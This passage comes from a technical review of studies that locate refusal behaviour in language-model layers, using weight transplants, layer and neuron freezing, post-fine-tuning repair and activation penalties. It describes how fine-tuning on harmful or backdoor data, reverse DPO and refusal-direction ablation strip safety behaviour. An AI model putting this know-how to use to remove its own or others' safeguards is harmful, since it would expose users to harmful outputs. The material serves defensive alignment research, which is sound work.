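Copying activations from an aligned model, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did with their safety neurons, also brings in the effects of all the changes in that model's earlier layers. Another version of their study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), reports that copying the activations of about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of the safety performance, so this result can't be compared with copying 5% of the weights.

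Transplantation shows which weights are enough to produce refusal in the base model, but it can miss weights that matter only in combination.

### The models and the prompts

One pair is RealSafe-R1-7B and its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers. The other is saferlhf_ultra_sft and plain Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers each. The aligned model in this second pair descends from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (according to its page on the hosting company Featherless' site, *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft*, 2025), so the refusals it transfers could come from Meta's training instead of the later safety training.

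The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard collection, and from TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, which pair each harmful prompt with a similar benign one. The researchers kept only prompts that the aligned model refused and the base model answered, up to 30 from each collection. They later used the same kind of filter to build a validation set of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts for RealSafe. They read every answer themselves and counted only explicit rejections on grounds of harm or ethics as refusals.

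With this filter, the base model refuses 0% of the prompts and the aligned model refuses 100%, so the percentage that a hybrid refuses is the share of refusals restored. The results apply only to prompts on which the two models differ, not to harmful requests in general.

Some of the refusals credited to copied weights may be due to chance. The models choose their words partly at random (at a temperature of 0.6), so a base model that answered a borderline prompt during filtering might refuse it on another attempt. The paper gives no figures for a second run of the unchanged base model. Chance refusals matter most for the small counts in the RealSafe pair. In the Llama pair, most single blocks gave no refusals at all, so the base model can rarely have refused by chance.

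### MLP weights and attention weights

The table gives the number of refusals for each group of copied weights. The groups defined by layer include both attention and MLP weights. The columns for 90 prompts give the totals across the three smaller sets.

| Weights copied | RealSafe, 90 harmful | RealSafe, 100 harmful | RealSafe, 100 benign | Llama pair, 90 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 17 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
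| All MLP | 63 | 61 | 33 | 42 |
| First five layers | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle five layers | 21 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First half | 29 | 24 | 4 | 30 |
| Second half | 38 | 44 | 7 | 2 |

Copying the MLP weights restored far more refusal than copying the attention weights in both pairs, and the difference on the larger set is much too big to be chance. But there are also far more MLP weights. In the RealSafe architecture, all the attention matrices hold about 820 million weights, almost exactly as many as the MLP matrices of four layers. Copying the attention weights gave 8 refusals on the larger set, and copying a four-layer MLP block gave between 4 and 13, so attention did about as well as a typical MLP block of the same size.

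The Llama pair gives a similar result, though its counts are small. Its attention matrices hold nearly as many weights as two MLP blocks. They produced 5 refusals on the 90 prompts, while the first two MLP blocks that the researchers selected for each set produced 7 in total. So the MLP blocks together carry more of the refusal behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that safety training put more of it in the MLP weights than their number would explain.

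Attention weights also matter more in combination with MLP weights than alone. The aligned RealSafe model refused all 100 prompts during filtering, but copying its MLP weights restored only 61 of those refusals. Most of the other 39 presumably depend on the aligned attention weights as well, although smaller parts of the model, such as the token embeddings, may contribute.

Copying the MLP weights also transfers over-refusal. The hybrid with all of RealSafe's MLP weights refused 33 of the 100 benign prompts. The researchers selected these prompts by a rule analogous to the one for harmful prompts, keeping those that the aligned model wrongly refused. The hybrid therefore reproduced about a third of these mistakes, along with 61% of the refusals of harmful prompts, and its rate of over-refusal in ordinary use can't be read from this figure. Copying the second half of the network gave a better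 balance, transferring 44% of the refusals of harmful prompts and 7% of the mistakes. Zong and colleagues found no over-refusal from the MLP weights in the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, but only five benign prompts had passed the filter.

### Is refusal concentrated in the middle?

To look for a concentration by depth, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. These are the refusals on each set of 30 harmful prompts:

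| Layers copied | RealSafe, TwinPrompt | RealSafe, SGXSTest | RealSafe, AdvBench | Llama, TwinPrompt | Llama, SGXSTest | Llama, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
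| 28–31 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers then ran a greedy search on each set. It starts with the best single block, then repeatedly adds the remaining block that most increases the number of refusals, until all the MLP weights are in place. All six searches selected layers 8 to 11 first, which is the main evidence that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network.

In four of the six searches, layers 8 to 11 led by only one refusal. In the other two, they tied with other blocks on refusals and won on a secondary criterion, the number of answers that were safe without being explicit refusals. One of these ties was in the Llama pair on SGXSTest, where no block produced any refusals. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 never produced more than 2 refusals out of 30.

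A lead of one refusal means little, as a further test by the same researchers shows. They took the orders from the three RealSafe searches and tested the resulting hybrids on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Every order ends with all seven blocks in place, so the final hybrid has the same weights each time, yet it refused 3 prompts at the end of two orders and 6 at the end of the third. Zong and colleagues say the result depends on the order, but because the final models are identical, the difference can only come from random sampling or from how the researchers judged the answers.

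Still, layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. If all blocks were equally effective and the searches independent, the same block would come first every time in about one case in 25,000. The searches within each pair aren't fully independent, because they test the same hybrids, but these layers probably do have some advantage.

But the advantage is small. On the validation set, these layers gave 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23 and 8 for layers 4 to 7. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for a 13% rate is about 8% to 21%, so the order of these three blocks is uncertain. The researchers also single out layer 8 within the block, but it led the next-best single layer by only one refusal on each of the three sets. On SGXSTest, layer 8 alone gave 5 refusals, compared with 3 for the whole block.

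The results for the two halves of the network fit the claim poorly. On the validation set, the first half of RealSafe gave 24 refusals and the second half gave 44, even though the first half contains the best single block, layers 8 to 11. After selecting that block, the greedy search on this set added the three blocks from layer 16 to layer 27 before any other block from the first half. Copying five whole layers from the middle gave 8 refusals, the same as copying five from either end, although the middle five may not overlap much with layers 8 to 11.

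In the Llama pair, the first half of the layers gave 30 refusals on the 90 prompts and the second half gave 2, the reverse of the RealSafe pattern. A group of layers at a similar depth may have the largest effect in both pairs, but the rest of the effect comes from opposite halves of the network.

### Why the blocks don't add up

In the greedy searches, adding a block sometimes reduced refusals, and a block's effect depended on which blocks were already in place, so the blocks don't each make a fixed contribution. Each cell in this table gives the total number of refusals, followed by the layers added at that step.

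| Blocks copied | RealSafe, 100 prompts | Llama pair, TwinPrompt, 30 prompts | Llama pair, SGXSTest, 30 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 (8–11) | 2 (8–11) | 0 (8–11) |
| 2 | 29 (16–19) | 4 (12–15) | 1 (24–27) |
| 3 | 42 (20–23) | 7 (16–19) | 1 (4–7) |
| 4 | 52 (24–27) | 12 (4–7) | 2 (12–15) |
| 5 | 54 (4–7) | 11 (0–3) | 2 (16–19) |
| 6 | 64 (12–15) | 10 (28–31) | 8 (0–3) |
| 7 | 61 (0–3) | 12 (24–27) | 4 (20–23) |
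| 8 | – | 21 (20–23) | 4 (28–31) |

The effect of copying a block of layers depends on which blocks have already been copied, and layers 20 to 23 of the Llama pair show this most clearly. Copied alone, they produced no refusals on any set. Added last on TwinPrompt, they raised the number of refusals from 12 to 21, but added seventh on SGXSTest, they lowered it from 8 to 4. In RealSafe, layers 16 to 19 produced between 4 and 7 refusals alone but added 16 when layers 8 to 11 were already in place. Ranking blocks by copying them one at a time would miss most of these effects.

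A variation on the invented ten-layer network shows how this can happen. Suppose safety training changes layer 5 so that it writes the refusal signal in a new form, R′, and changes layer 8 so that it turns R′ into "I cannot". Copying either layer alone into the base model produces no refusals, because the base model's layer 8 can't use R′ and its layer 5 doesn't write it. Copying both makes the model refuse.

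Now suppose training also makes the MLP in layer 3 write the harm signal in a new form, and makes the attention in layer 4 pass this form on to layer 5. If researchers copy only MLP weights, adding layer 3 breaks a chain that worked without it, because the base model's attention in layer 4 can't pass on the new form. This could explain why copying all the MLP weights isn't always best. The aligned MLPs were trained with the aligned attention weights, but the hybrid combines them with the base model's attention.

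Zong and colleagues emphasise that copying six blocks can produce more refusals than copying all seven, as it did on the validation set (64 against 61). A difference of three could easily be chance. The search is also biased towards intermediate steps, because it picks the highest of several noisy counts at each one, while there is only one way to copy all seven blocks. The larger drops, such as the one from 24 to 19 on RealSafe's TwinPrompt set, are better evidence of interference, though they come from only 30 prompts.

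On the validation set, the 64 harmful and 23 benign refusals reported for six blocks probably describe different hybrids. The paper lists the blocks in different orders for harmful and benign prompts. The six blocks behind the 64 refusals leave out layers 0 to 3, whereas the six behind the 23 seem to leave out layers 16 to 19. The rise in benign refusals from 23 with six blocks to 33 with seven may therefore not be a good reason to stop at six. Better evidence comes from RealSafe's TwinPrompt set, where the paper reports 24 harmful and 9 benign refusals with six blocks, compared with 19 and 11 with all seven.

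### Copying half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct

When Li and colleagues copied each half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into its base model, the second half improved the answers to harmful questions without producing refusals. When asked how to rob a bank, for example, the base model gave three very short steps, while the version with the copied second half wrote a fuller answer about assembling a team and planning the escape.

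The scores for this experiment measure coherence, detail and relevance, not safety, so a detailed harmful answer scores higher than a vague one. The first half of the layers barely raised the score, but it may still have made the model refuse. Li and colleagues give no refusal count for it, even though it contains layers 6 to 12, which they had identified as the model's safety layers. That count would have been the most useful result, because if the first half had transferred refusal, it would have supported their claim that these layers hold the safety mechanism.

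The Llama pair of Zong and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence. There, too, the second half of the layers transferred almost no refusal, while the first half transferred a third of it. The later layers of these Llama models may be able to produce a refusal only when earlier layers supply the signal for one.

RealSafe may differ because of the model it started from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) cites earlier work showing that models become much less safe when developers train them on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. If the distilled model kept some ability to recognise harmful requests but lost the tendency to refuse them, RealSafe's safety training might have needed to change mostly later layers. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two pairs also differ in architecture and training data.

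### Training only some of the layers

In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared layers of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, to see where refusal is easiest to teach. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that differed between safe and unsafe answers at a chosen layer, then started LoRA training from those features' directions. Another language model rated the trained model's answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted answers rated 1 or 2 as safe.

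| Layers used | Harm score | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.88 | 52.8% |
| 5 | 1.27 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 1.22 | 95.4% |
| 20 | 1.21 | 96.2% |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 1.17 | 96.8% |
| All 26 | 1.38 | 92.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that layers 15 and 20 are better than shallow layers, but the differences are very small compared with the improvement over the original model. Layer 5 did almost as well, even though safe and unsafe examples hardly separated there. Using all the layers gave the worst of the five results, which they attribute to noise from layers without safety-related information.

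It isn't clear that the experiment trained only the chosen layers. The paper says that training one layer changes about 0.02% of the model's parameters, but that the full method changes 0.24%, which would correspond to about twelve layers, not four. The experiment may instead be comparing the layers that supplied the starting directions. Responses rated safe also aren't always sensible refusals. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model responds to a question about smuggling drugs by asking who the user's favourite superhero is.

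The settings list only the attention output matrices as trained. If that is right, Wang and colleagues made Gemma-2-2B much safer without changing any MLP weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that training only the MLPs of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model worked about as well as training the MLPs and attention together. Either part seems able to learn refusal, so the transplant results show where particular training runs changed the model, but not where refusal has to be.

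Xue and Mirzasoleiman also compared depths in the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 48 layers. They trained it to refuse harmful requests using LoRA on 16 layers at a time: 5 to 20, 17 to 32 or 25 to 40. The middle group gave the best balance between safety and performance on reasoning tests. This is a reason to train the middle layers, but it isn't evidence that only they can produce refusal, because training another group could teach the model to refuse just as well but damage its reasoning more.

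## Does freezing the located layers keep a model refusing?

Freezing the located layers protects refusal well when the fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, but much less when they do. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 ordinary and 200 harmful examples with its safety layers frozen, and it still answered 68.3% of harmful test questions. It is also uncertain how much the choice of layers matters, because most comparisons change both the position and the number of frozen layers at once. All the models protected in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

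### The freezing experiment

Li and colleagues call their method safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT). It trains every layer except the safety layers, which they had located by scaling weights. They tested it with four kinds of training data:

- ordinary data, with 1,000 examples from a collection that mixes finance questions and general conversation;
- implicit data, with 4,000 examples whose answers all open with "Sure, the answer is";
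- backdoor data, with 1,500 examples that pair this opening with a trigger phrase in the instruction, and 1,500 ordinary examples;
- partly harmful data, with 1,000 ordinary examples and 50, 100 or 200 harmful ones.

The table shows harmful rates before and after training on the implicit data. The last two columns are controls, in which the researchers froze all the layers before the band or all the layers after it. The frozen layers are in brackets, counted from 0.

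| Model | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.77% | 42.69% | 6.15% (6–12) | 65.77% (0–5) | 33.65% (13–31) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.35% | 58.85% | 6.73% (6–14) | 70.96% (0–5) | 50.58% (15–31) |
| gemma-2b-it | 3.27% | 54.04% | 6.35% (6–11) | 57.88% (0–5) | 44.42% (12–17) |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.77% | 87.69% | 3.27% (11–15) | 65.58% (0–10) | 58.65% (16–31) |

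The other harmless data gave similar results. After training on ordinary data, the four models had harmful rates between 10.58% and 44.42% with nothing frozen, and between 2.88% and 9.62% with the safety layers frozen. After training on backdoor data, the rates were between 48.08% and 80.96% with nothing frozen, and between 5.19% and 9.04% with the safety layers frozen.

A model that learned nothing from the new data would also keep refusing, so the researchers checked that the models still learned the task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on implicit data, the overlap between its answers and the reference answers (Rouge-L) was 0.311 with the safety layers frozen and 0.299 with nothing frozen. Its MMLU exam scores were 62.9% and 62.6%, respectively. Freezing seven layers therefore did not noticeably limit what the model learned.

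Harmful examples weakened the protection. These are the harmful rates after training on the partly harmful data:

| Harmful examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones | Llama-2, nothing frozen | Llama-2, safety layers frozen | Phi-3, nothing frozen | Phi-3, safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

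Freezing helped in every case and did better than Lisa, a defence that limits how far a model drifts during fine-tuning. With Lisa, after fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples, Llama-2 answered 80.3% of harmful questions and Phi-3 answered 87.4%. But a model that answers more than two thirds of harmful questions has lost most of its refusal. The training was also gentler than in the other experiments, with a learning rate 30 times lower for Llama-2 and 60 times lower for Phi-3, so the two tables can't be compared directly.

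Freezing also gave partial protection against reverse DPO, an attack that trains a model to prefer harmful answers. The harmful rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose to 41.6% with nothing frozen and to 10.8% with the safety layers frozen.

### Why refusal can fail with the layers frozen

Freezing a layer fixes the function it computes, but its inputs can still change if any earlier layer is trainable. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct with layers 6 to 12 frozen, training can still change the vectors that layers 0 to 5 pass to the frozen layers and how layers 13 to 31 process their output.

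Suppose a frozen band adds a refusal signal of 1.2 for harmful requests, and the model refuses when the signal exceeds 1. If a later layer learns to subtract 0.3, the signal falls to 0.9 and the model answers, even though the weights in the band have not changed.

The type of training data may matter so much because only some data rewards the model for answering harmful requests. If the examples contain no such requests, any loss of refusal is a side effect of training. But when some examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, the model can fit them only by answering. Freezing the safety layers still leaves 23 trainable layers in Llama-2 and 27 in Phi-3, which is apparently enough for the model to learn to comply anyway.

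The experiment therefore shows that these layers need protecting during some kinds of fine-tuning, but not that they store the refusal behaviour.

### Does it matter which layers are frozen?

Li and colleagues conclude from their controls that freezing other layers is ineffective. In most models, the control layers differ from the safety layers in number as well as position. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they compared seven safety layers with six layers before them and 19 after them.

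Freezing the safety layers protects a model better than freezing the later layers, and the number of frozen layers can't explain the difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a harmful rate of 33.65% with 19 later layers frozen, but 6.15% with only the seven safety layers frozen. In Phi-3, both control bands were more than twice as long as the band of five safety layers, but freezing either one protected the model much less.

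The control that freezes layers 13 to 31 has a different problem, because it forces the model to learn everything in layers 0 to 12. These include the whole band, so the band's weights may change more than they would in full fine-tuning. Freezing only layers 13 to 19 would be a fairer comparison, because it would leave 25 layers to train, as freezing the band does. Larger changes to the band may also explain why freezing layers 0 to 5 gave three of the four models a higher harmful rate than freezing nothing. The researchers report no task scores for the controls, so it is unclear whether those models learned the new data equally well.

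The results for gemma-2b-it are the most informative because its 18 layers divide into three groups of six. After training on implicit data, the harmful rate was 57.88% with the first group frozen, 6.35% with the middle group frozen and 44.42% with the last group frozen. After training on ordinary data, the rates were 19.42%, 5.58% and 19.81%. These differences are large, and the researchers had chosen the middle group by scaling weights, before any fine-tuning. The results are good evidence that position matters in this model when the data are harmless, but they don't identify exactly which layers to freeze. Freezing layers 4 to 9 or 8 to 13 might have worked just as well.

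A full test would freeze each possible band of seven consecutive layers in turn. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 26 such bands. For each one, researchers would train the model on the same data to the same training loss, repeat the training several times, and then compare the harmful rates across bands. If the safety layers were special, the harmful rate would be clearly lowest when layers 6 to 12 were frozen.

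Lee, Lee and colleagues came closer to this test for harmful data and found that the located bands had no advantage over equal numbers of other layers. The harmful-data results of Li and colleagues are compatible with this, because they compared the frozen band with full fine-tuning and with Lisa but not with other frozen layers. Their models may have kept more of their refusal simply because fewer layers were trained on the harmful examples. The choice of layers may therefore matter for harmless data, which weakens refusal as a side effect, but matter little when the data train the model to comply with harmful requests.

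### Freezing neurons instead of layers

Safety-related weights might be scattered across the network, in which case freezing whole layers would miss some of them and freeze many unrelated weights. Li and colleagues tested this possibility by freezing the "security-critical neurons" that Wei and colleagues had identified in 2024, keeping the frozen share of the model as large as in SPPFT. This made little difference. After training on implicit data, the harmful rate was 41.92% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 42.69% when nothing was frozen, and 81.35% for Phi-3, compared with 87.69%. According to Li and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had also found that freezing these neurons did not preserve safety.

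Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, report a better result from freezing about 7.5% of a model's units. They hypothesize that safety training teaches a model little more than a choice between complying and refusing and a few standard refusals, so a small number of units should be enough to support this behaviour.

Li and Kim score each unit (a neuron or channel in the attention or MLP part of a layer) on both safety data and general data, using how much its activation varies and how large its outgoing weights are. Units with a much higher safety score count as exclusive safety units, and units that matter for both purposes count as complex units. Exclusive safety units make up only 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Removing them raised the success rate of harmful requests without a system prompt from 18% to 84%, but lowered average accuracy on general tasks only from 58.3%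 to 56.9%.

They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions. In one setting, they froze the exclusive safety units and the 6% of units that ranked highest among the complex ones. In the other, they froze all the complex units too, which brought the frozen share of Llama-2 to about 72%. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that the model did not refuse, as judged by keywords.

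| Model and data | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | About 7.5% of units frozen | All safety and complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.19% | 5.3% | 2.96% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.19% | 11.92% | 3.65% | 2.88% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 1.54% | 14.24% | 11.2% | 10.95% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 1.54% | 61.15% | 51.38% | 40.58% |

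The best result was for Llama-2 on Dolly, where freezing 7.5% of the units prevented about 70% of the increase. In Llama-3 on the same data, it prevented only about a sixth. The method helped in every case, but it didn't keep Llama-3 safe.

To save computation, Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers of Llama-3, which include six of the seven safety layers that Li and colleagues identified. The model still answered about half of the AdvBench requests after training on Dolly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that freezing the safety layers is enough to keep a model refusing when it is trained on harmless data. But the two experiments used different data and training settings, and freezing layers 0 to 5 along with the safety layers may have forced more change into the later layers.

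Several differences could explain why freezing units worked better for Li and Kim than freezing the components identified by Wei and colleagues did. One is that Li and Kim select whole neurons and channels, whereas they describe the earlier work as selecting individual weights. If a neuron computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and only the first weight is frozen, training can still change the second to −0.5, which lowers the output for an input of (1, 1) from 1 to 0. Freezing the whole neuron prevents this because both weights stay fixed.

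Li and Kim also protect units that serve both safety and general ability, which a search for purely safety-related weights might miss. Their training was more cautious too, with all the complex units frozen for one epoch before they froze only 7.5% of the units.

The researchers doubled the training epochs for their method so that its final training loss was no higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, so the model probably did not stay safe by learning less. They also compared it with LoRA and two other methods that train few parameters. All three damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did, which shows that training fewer parameters does not in itself protect safety. A closer control would freeze a random 7.5% of the units in the same layers.

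### Repairing layers after fine-tuning

In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues repair the model after fine-tuning has damaged it. Their method measures which layers have drifted most and restores the safety-related neurons there, rather than in a fixed band chosen in advance.

They began with the base model Llama-3-8B and aligned it using LoRA. They then built a reference model with exaggerated safety training:

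reference = aligned + 0.9 × (aligned − less aligned)

Here "aligned" means the LoRA weights after preference training, and "less aligned" means the weights after training on example answers only. The method selects the 20% of neurons in the reference model that matter most for safe answers. After fine-tuning, it computes the cosine similarity between these neurons' weights in each layer and their weights in the reference model. It then chooses, partly at random, the layers in which to replace the selected neurons with those of the reference model, and is more likely to choose layers with lower similarity.

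Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the model to classify film reviews, using data with 5% harmful examples, and then tested the repair. A separate classifier judged 56.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests unsafe. The repair reduced this to 20.4% without lowering accuracy on the reviews. Selecting neurons at random instead reduced it only to 46.1%, so the choice of neurons accounts for most of the improvement. This control doesn't test the choice of layers.

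Part of the benefit comes from the exaggerated reference. In another test, with news classification as the task, the repair left 29.9% of answers unsafe with the exaggerated reference and 44.4% without it. The method therefore restores the weights that fine-tuning had damaged and also adds safety training that the original model never had.

The number of damaged layers depended heavily on how the model had been aligned. Of two models aligned with different preference methods, the ORPO model had fewer than a fifth as many damaged layers as the KTO model at the same similarity threshold. Yi and colleagues take this as a reason to choose layers separately for each model. However, they aligned the ORPO model with a learning rate 100 times higher, which could have made its safety weights larger and harder to disturb. The difference may reflect the training settings more than where each method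 puts safety behaviour.

### Protecting a direction instead of the weights

Another option is to leave every layer trainable and limit how far the activations move. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, apply this to models that become less safe when trained to reason. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples of worked reasoning, mostly mathematics and code, with no harmful content. Afterwards, the model fulfilled 25.3% of 300 harmful prompts, up from 13.3%. The problem depends on the model, since similar training did not raise this share in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B.

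To choose which layers to protect, they compared the model's activations before and after training using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This equals 1 when a set of prompts has the same arrangement in both models, apart from rotation and overall scale. For each layer they calculated

ratio(l) = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means training disturbed the arrangement of harmful prompts more than that of harmless ones. At layer 17, CKA was 0.780 for harmful prompts and 0.853 for harmless ones. Subtracting each from 1 gives a ratio of 0.220 / 0.147, or 1.50, the highest in the model. The ratio was at least 1.25 from layer 15 to layer 19 and below 1 from layer 21 onwards, so layers 15 to 19 of the 28 were selected.

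The boundaries depend partly on judgement. Zhu and colleagues include layer 19, which has a ratio of 1.25, but leave out layers 5, 6, 9 and 10, which have ratios between 1.31 and 1.33, because the activations there changed little in absolute terms. CKA at a given layer also reflects weight changes in all earlier layers, so the peak doesn't show that training altered safety-related weights in layers 15 to 19.

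Zhu and colleagues also trained two linear classifiers at every layer, one to predict whether a prompt was harmful and the other to predict whether the model would refuse a harmful prompt. After the reasoning training, the first was still about 98% accurate, but the second did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the model still detects harm but no longer acts on it.

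That conclusion is too strong. The paper's introduction says that refusal fell to chance level, but the trained model fulfilled only 25.3% of the harmful prompts. The classifier result means that the activations at the end of the prompt no longer predict which prompts the model will answer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the classifier was little better than guessing at some layers even before training. At layer 18, the first where it beat guessing, it scored 92.3%, compared with 91.7% for guessing. The collapse also occurred at every layer, so it is no reason to single out layers 15 to 19.

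Whether the model complies may also depend on the reasoning it writes after the prompt. After training, it wrote a reasoning trace before 60% of its answers to harmful prompts. Of the answers with a trace, 39.2% were harmful, compared with 4.2% of those without one. If so, a classifier that uses only the prompt lacks part of what determines whether the model complies.

The protection itself is an extra term in the training loss. For each layer, Zhu and colleagues compute a safety direction by subtracting the average activation after a compliant answer from the average after a standard refusal. (Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests instead.) The displacement d(l) is how far training has moved the activations along this direction:

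d(l) = (h(l) after training − h(l) before training) · safety direction

loss = ordinary training loss + 0.5 × mean of d(l)² over the chosen layers

They compute this penalty on the reasoning examples, so training needs no harmful prompts beyond those used to find the direction. These are the results for different choices of layers. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

| Model | Layers with the penalty | Harmful prompts fulfilled | SafetyBench score |
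|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Before reasoning training | 13.3% | 79.5% |
| | None | 25.3% | 76.5% |
| | 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% |
| | 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers) | Before reasoning training | 10.0% | 69.1% |
| | None | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| | 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| | 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| | 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% |

In the 7B model, the penalty on the selected layers brought safety back to its original level. The score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was modestly lower at 31.3%, compared with 35.7% after training without the penalty and 33.3% before any training. In the 3B model, penalizing the layers that CKA selected was not enough, and the researchers had to extend the penalty to 14 layers.

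Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to compensation, meaning that activations move further in layers the penalty doesn't cover. The 3B results partly support this, since the deeper layers moved about as much with the penalty on layers 20 to 26 as without any penalty. The explanation fits the 7B model less well. Extending the penalty to layer 23 increased the displacement at layer 24 from −2.66 to −5.90, but it was −19.30 with no penalty. The wider penalty also roughly halved the displacement in layers 25 to 27. The model was less safe with the wider penalty even though its last layers moved less overall, so displacement along this direction is at best a rough guide to behaviour.

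The results are also weak evidence about where safety behaviour sits. The vector at layer 19 depends on every earlier layer, so a penalty there restricts how all of them can change. The 7B experiments cover only the selected layers and a wider range that contains them. Applying the penalty to five other layers would show whether layers 15 to 19 are a better choice.

The penalty also seems to have worked differently in the two models. In the 3B model, the share of answers to harmful prompts that included a reasoning trace rose from 46% to 100%, and the share of those answers that were harmful fell from 42% to 10%. The 7B model wrote a trace for only 18% of harmful prompts, compared with 60% without the penalty, and its answers with a trace remained about as likely to be harmful (42%, compared with 39%). It became safer mainly because it reasoned about fewer harmful requests before answering.

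## Do the layers where refusal is read match the layers where the weight changes sit?

The layers seem to match in the three models that allow a comparison, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each, Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from a layer at most one away from the upper end of the band of layers that Li and colleagues found by scaling weights. But Li and colleagues started their search for the band by reading activations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Scaling also doesn't show which weights safety training changed. None of these studies measured how the weight changes in each layer affect the refusal direction, so the evidence for a match is indirect.

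### What a match would look like

Safety training changes a model's weights, but researchers read a refusal direction from the activations those weights produce. To compare the two, they have to work out how changing one layer's weights alters the reading at a later layer.

As before, h(l) is the vector that leaves layer l. Let c(l) be everything that layer l adds to the residual stream, and r̂ the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Arditi and colleagues use the vector that enters layer m, so the reading there is

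s(m) = r̂ · h(m − 1)

Suppose that training changes only the weights of layer l, which comes before layer m. The layer receives the same input as before but adds something slightly different:

δ(l) = c(l) with the new weights − c(l) with the old weights

The next layer's input has now shifted by δ(l). The residual stream carries this shift onwards, and the next layer also changes its own output in response. For a small shift, the response is J(l + 1) δ(l). Here J(k) is the Jacobian of layer k, a matrix that gives the rate at which the layer's output changes with its input. After one layer, the shift has become [I + J(l + 1)] δ(l), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every further layer multiplies the shift in the same way, so

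change in s(m) ≈ r̂ · [I + J(m − 1)] … [I + J(l + 1)] δ(l)

(Strictly, the vectors have to cover all token positions, because attention can carry a shift from one position to another. The reading then uses only one of them.)

Multiplying out the brackets gives r̂ · δ(l), which is what layer l writes along the refusal direction, plus terms for what later layers write in response. If training makes small changes in several layers, their effects on the reading add up. The effect on the gap between harmful and harmless requests is the average change over harmful requests minus the average change over harmless ones. Anything that training adds equally to both groups, such as a chatty tone, cancels out.

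The formula includes only layers before m because changes in layer m or later cannot affect the vector that enters layer m while the model reads the prompt. (They can once the model starts its reply, because later layers help choose the words that earlier layers then process.) For the direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, m is 12, which leaves layers 0 to 11 and the token embeddings. A match would therefore mean that the important weight changes lie shortly before the reading layer, not in it.

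Arditi and colleagues point out that subtracting the refusal direction from the vector that enters a layer has the same effect as subtracting it from the previous layer's MLP bias, a fixed vector that the MLP adds to its output. When they subtracted the direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%. A change to layer 11 alone could therefore switch refusal off, but that doesn't mean safety training made its own changes there.

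Changes after the reading layer can still affect how the model uses the signal. In the invented ten-layer network, fine-tuning layer 8 stopped the refusals even though layer 5 still wrote the refusal signal. A reading taken between those layers would have been the same before and after fine-tuning. The weights that build the signal can therefore be no later than the reading layer, but the reading doesn't limit where the weights that turn the signal into words can be.

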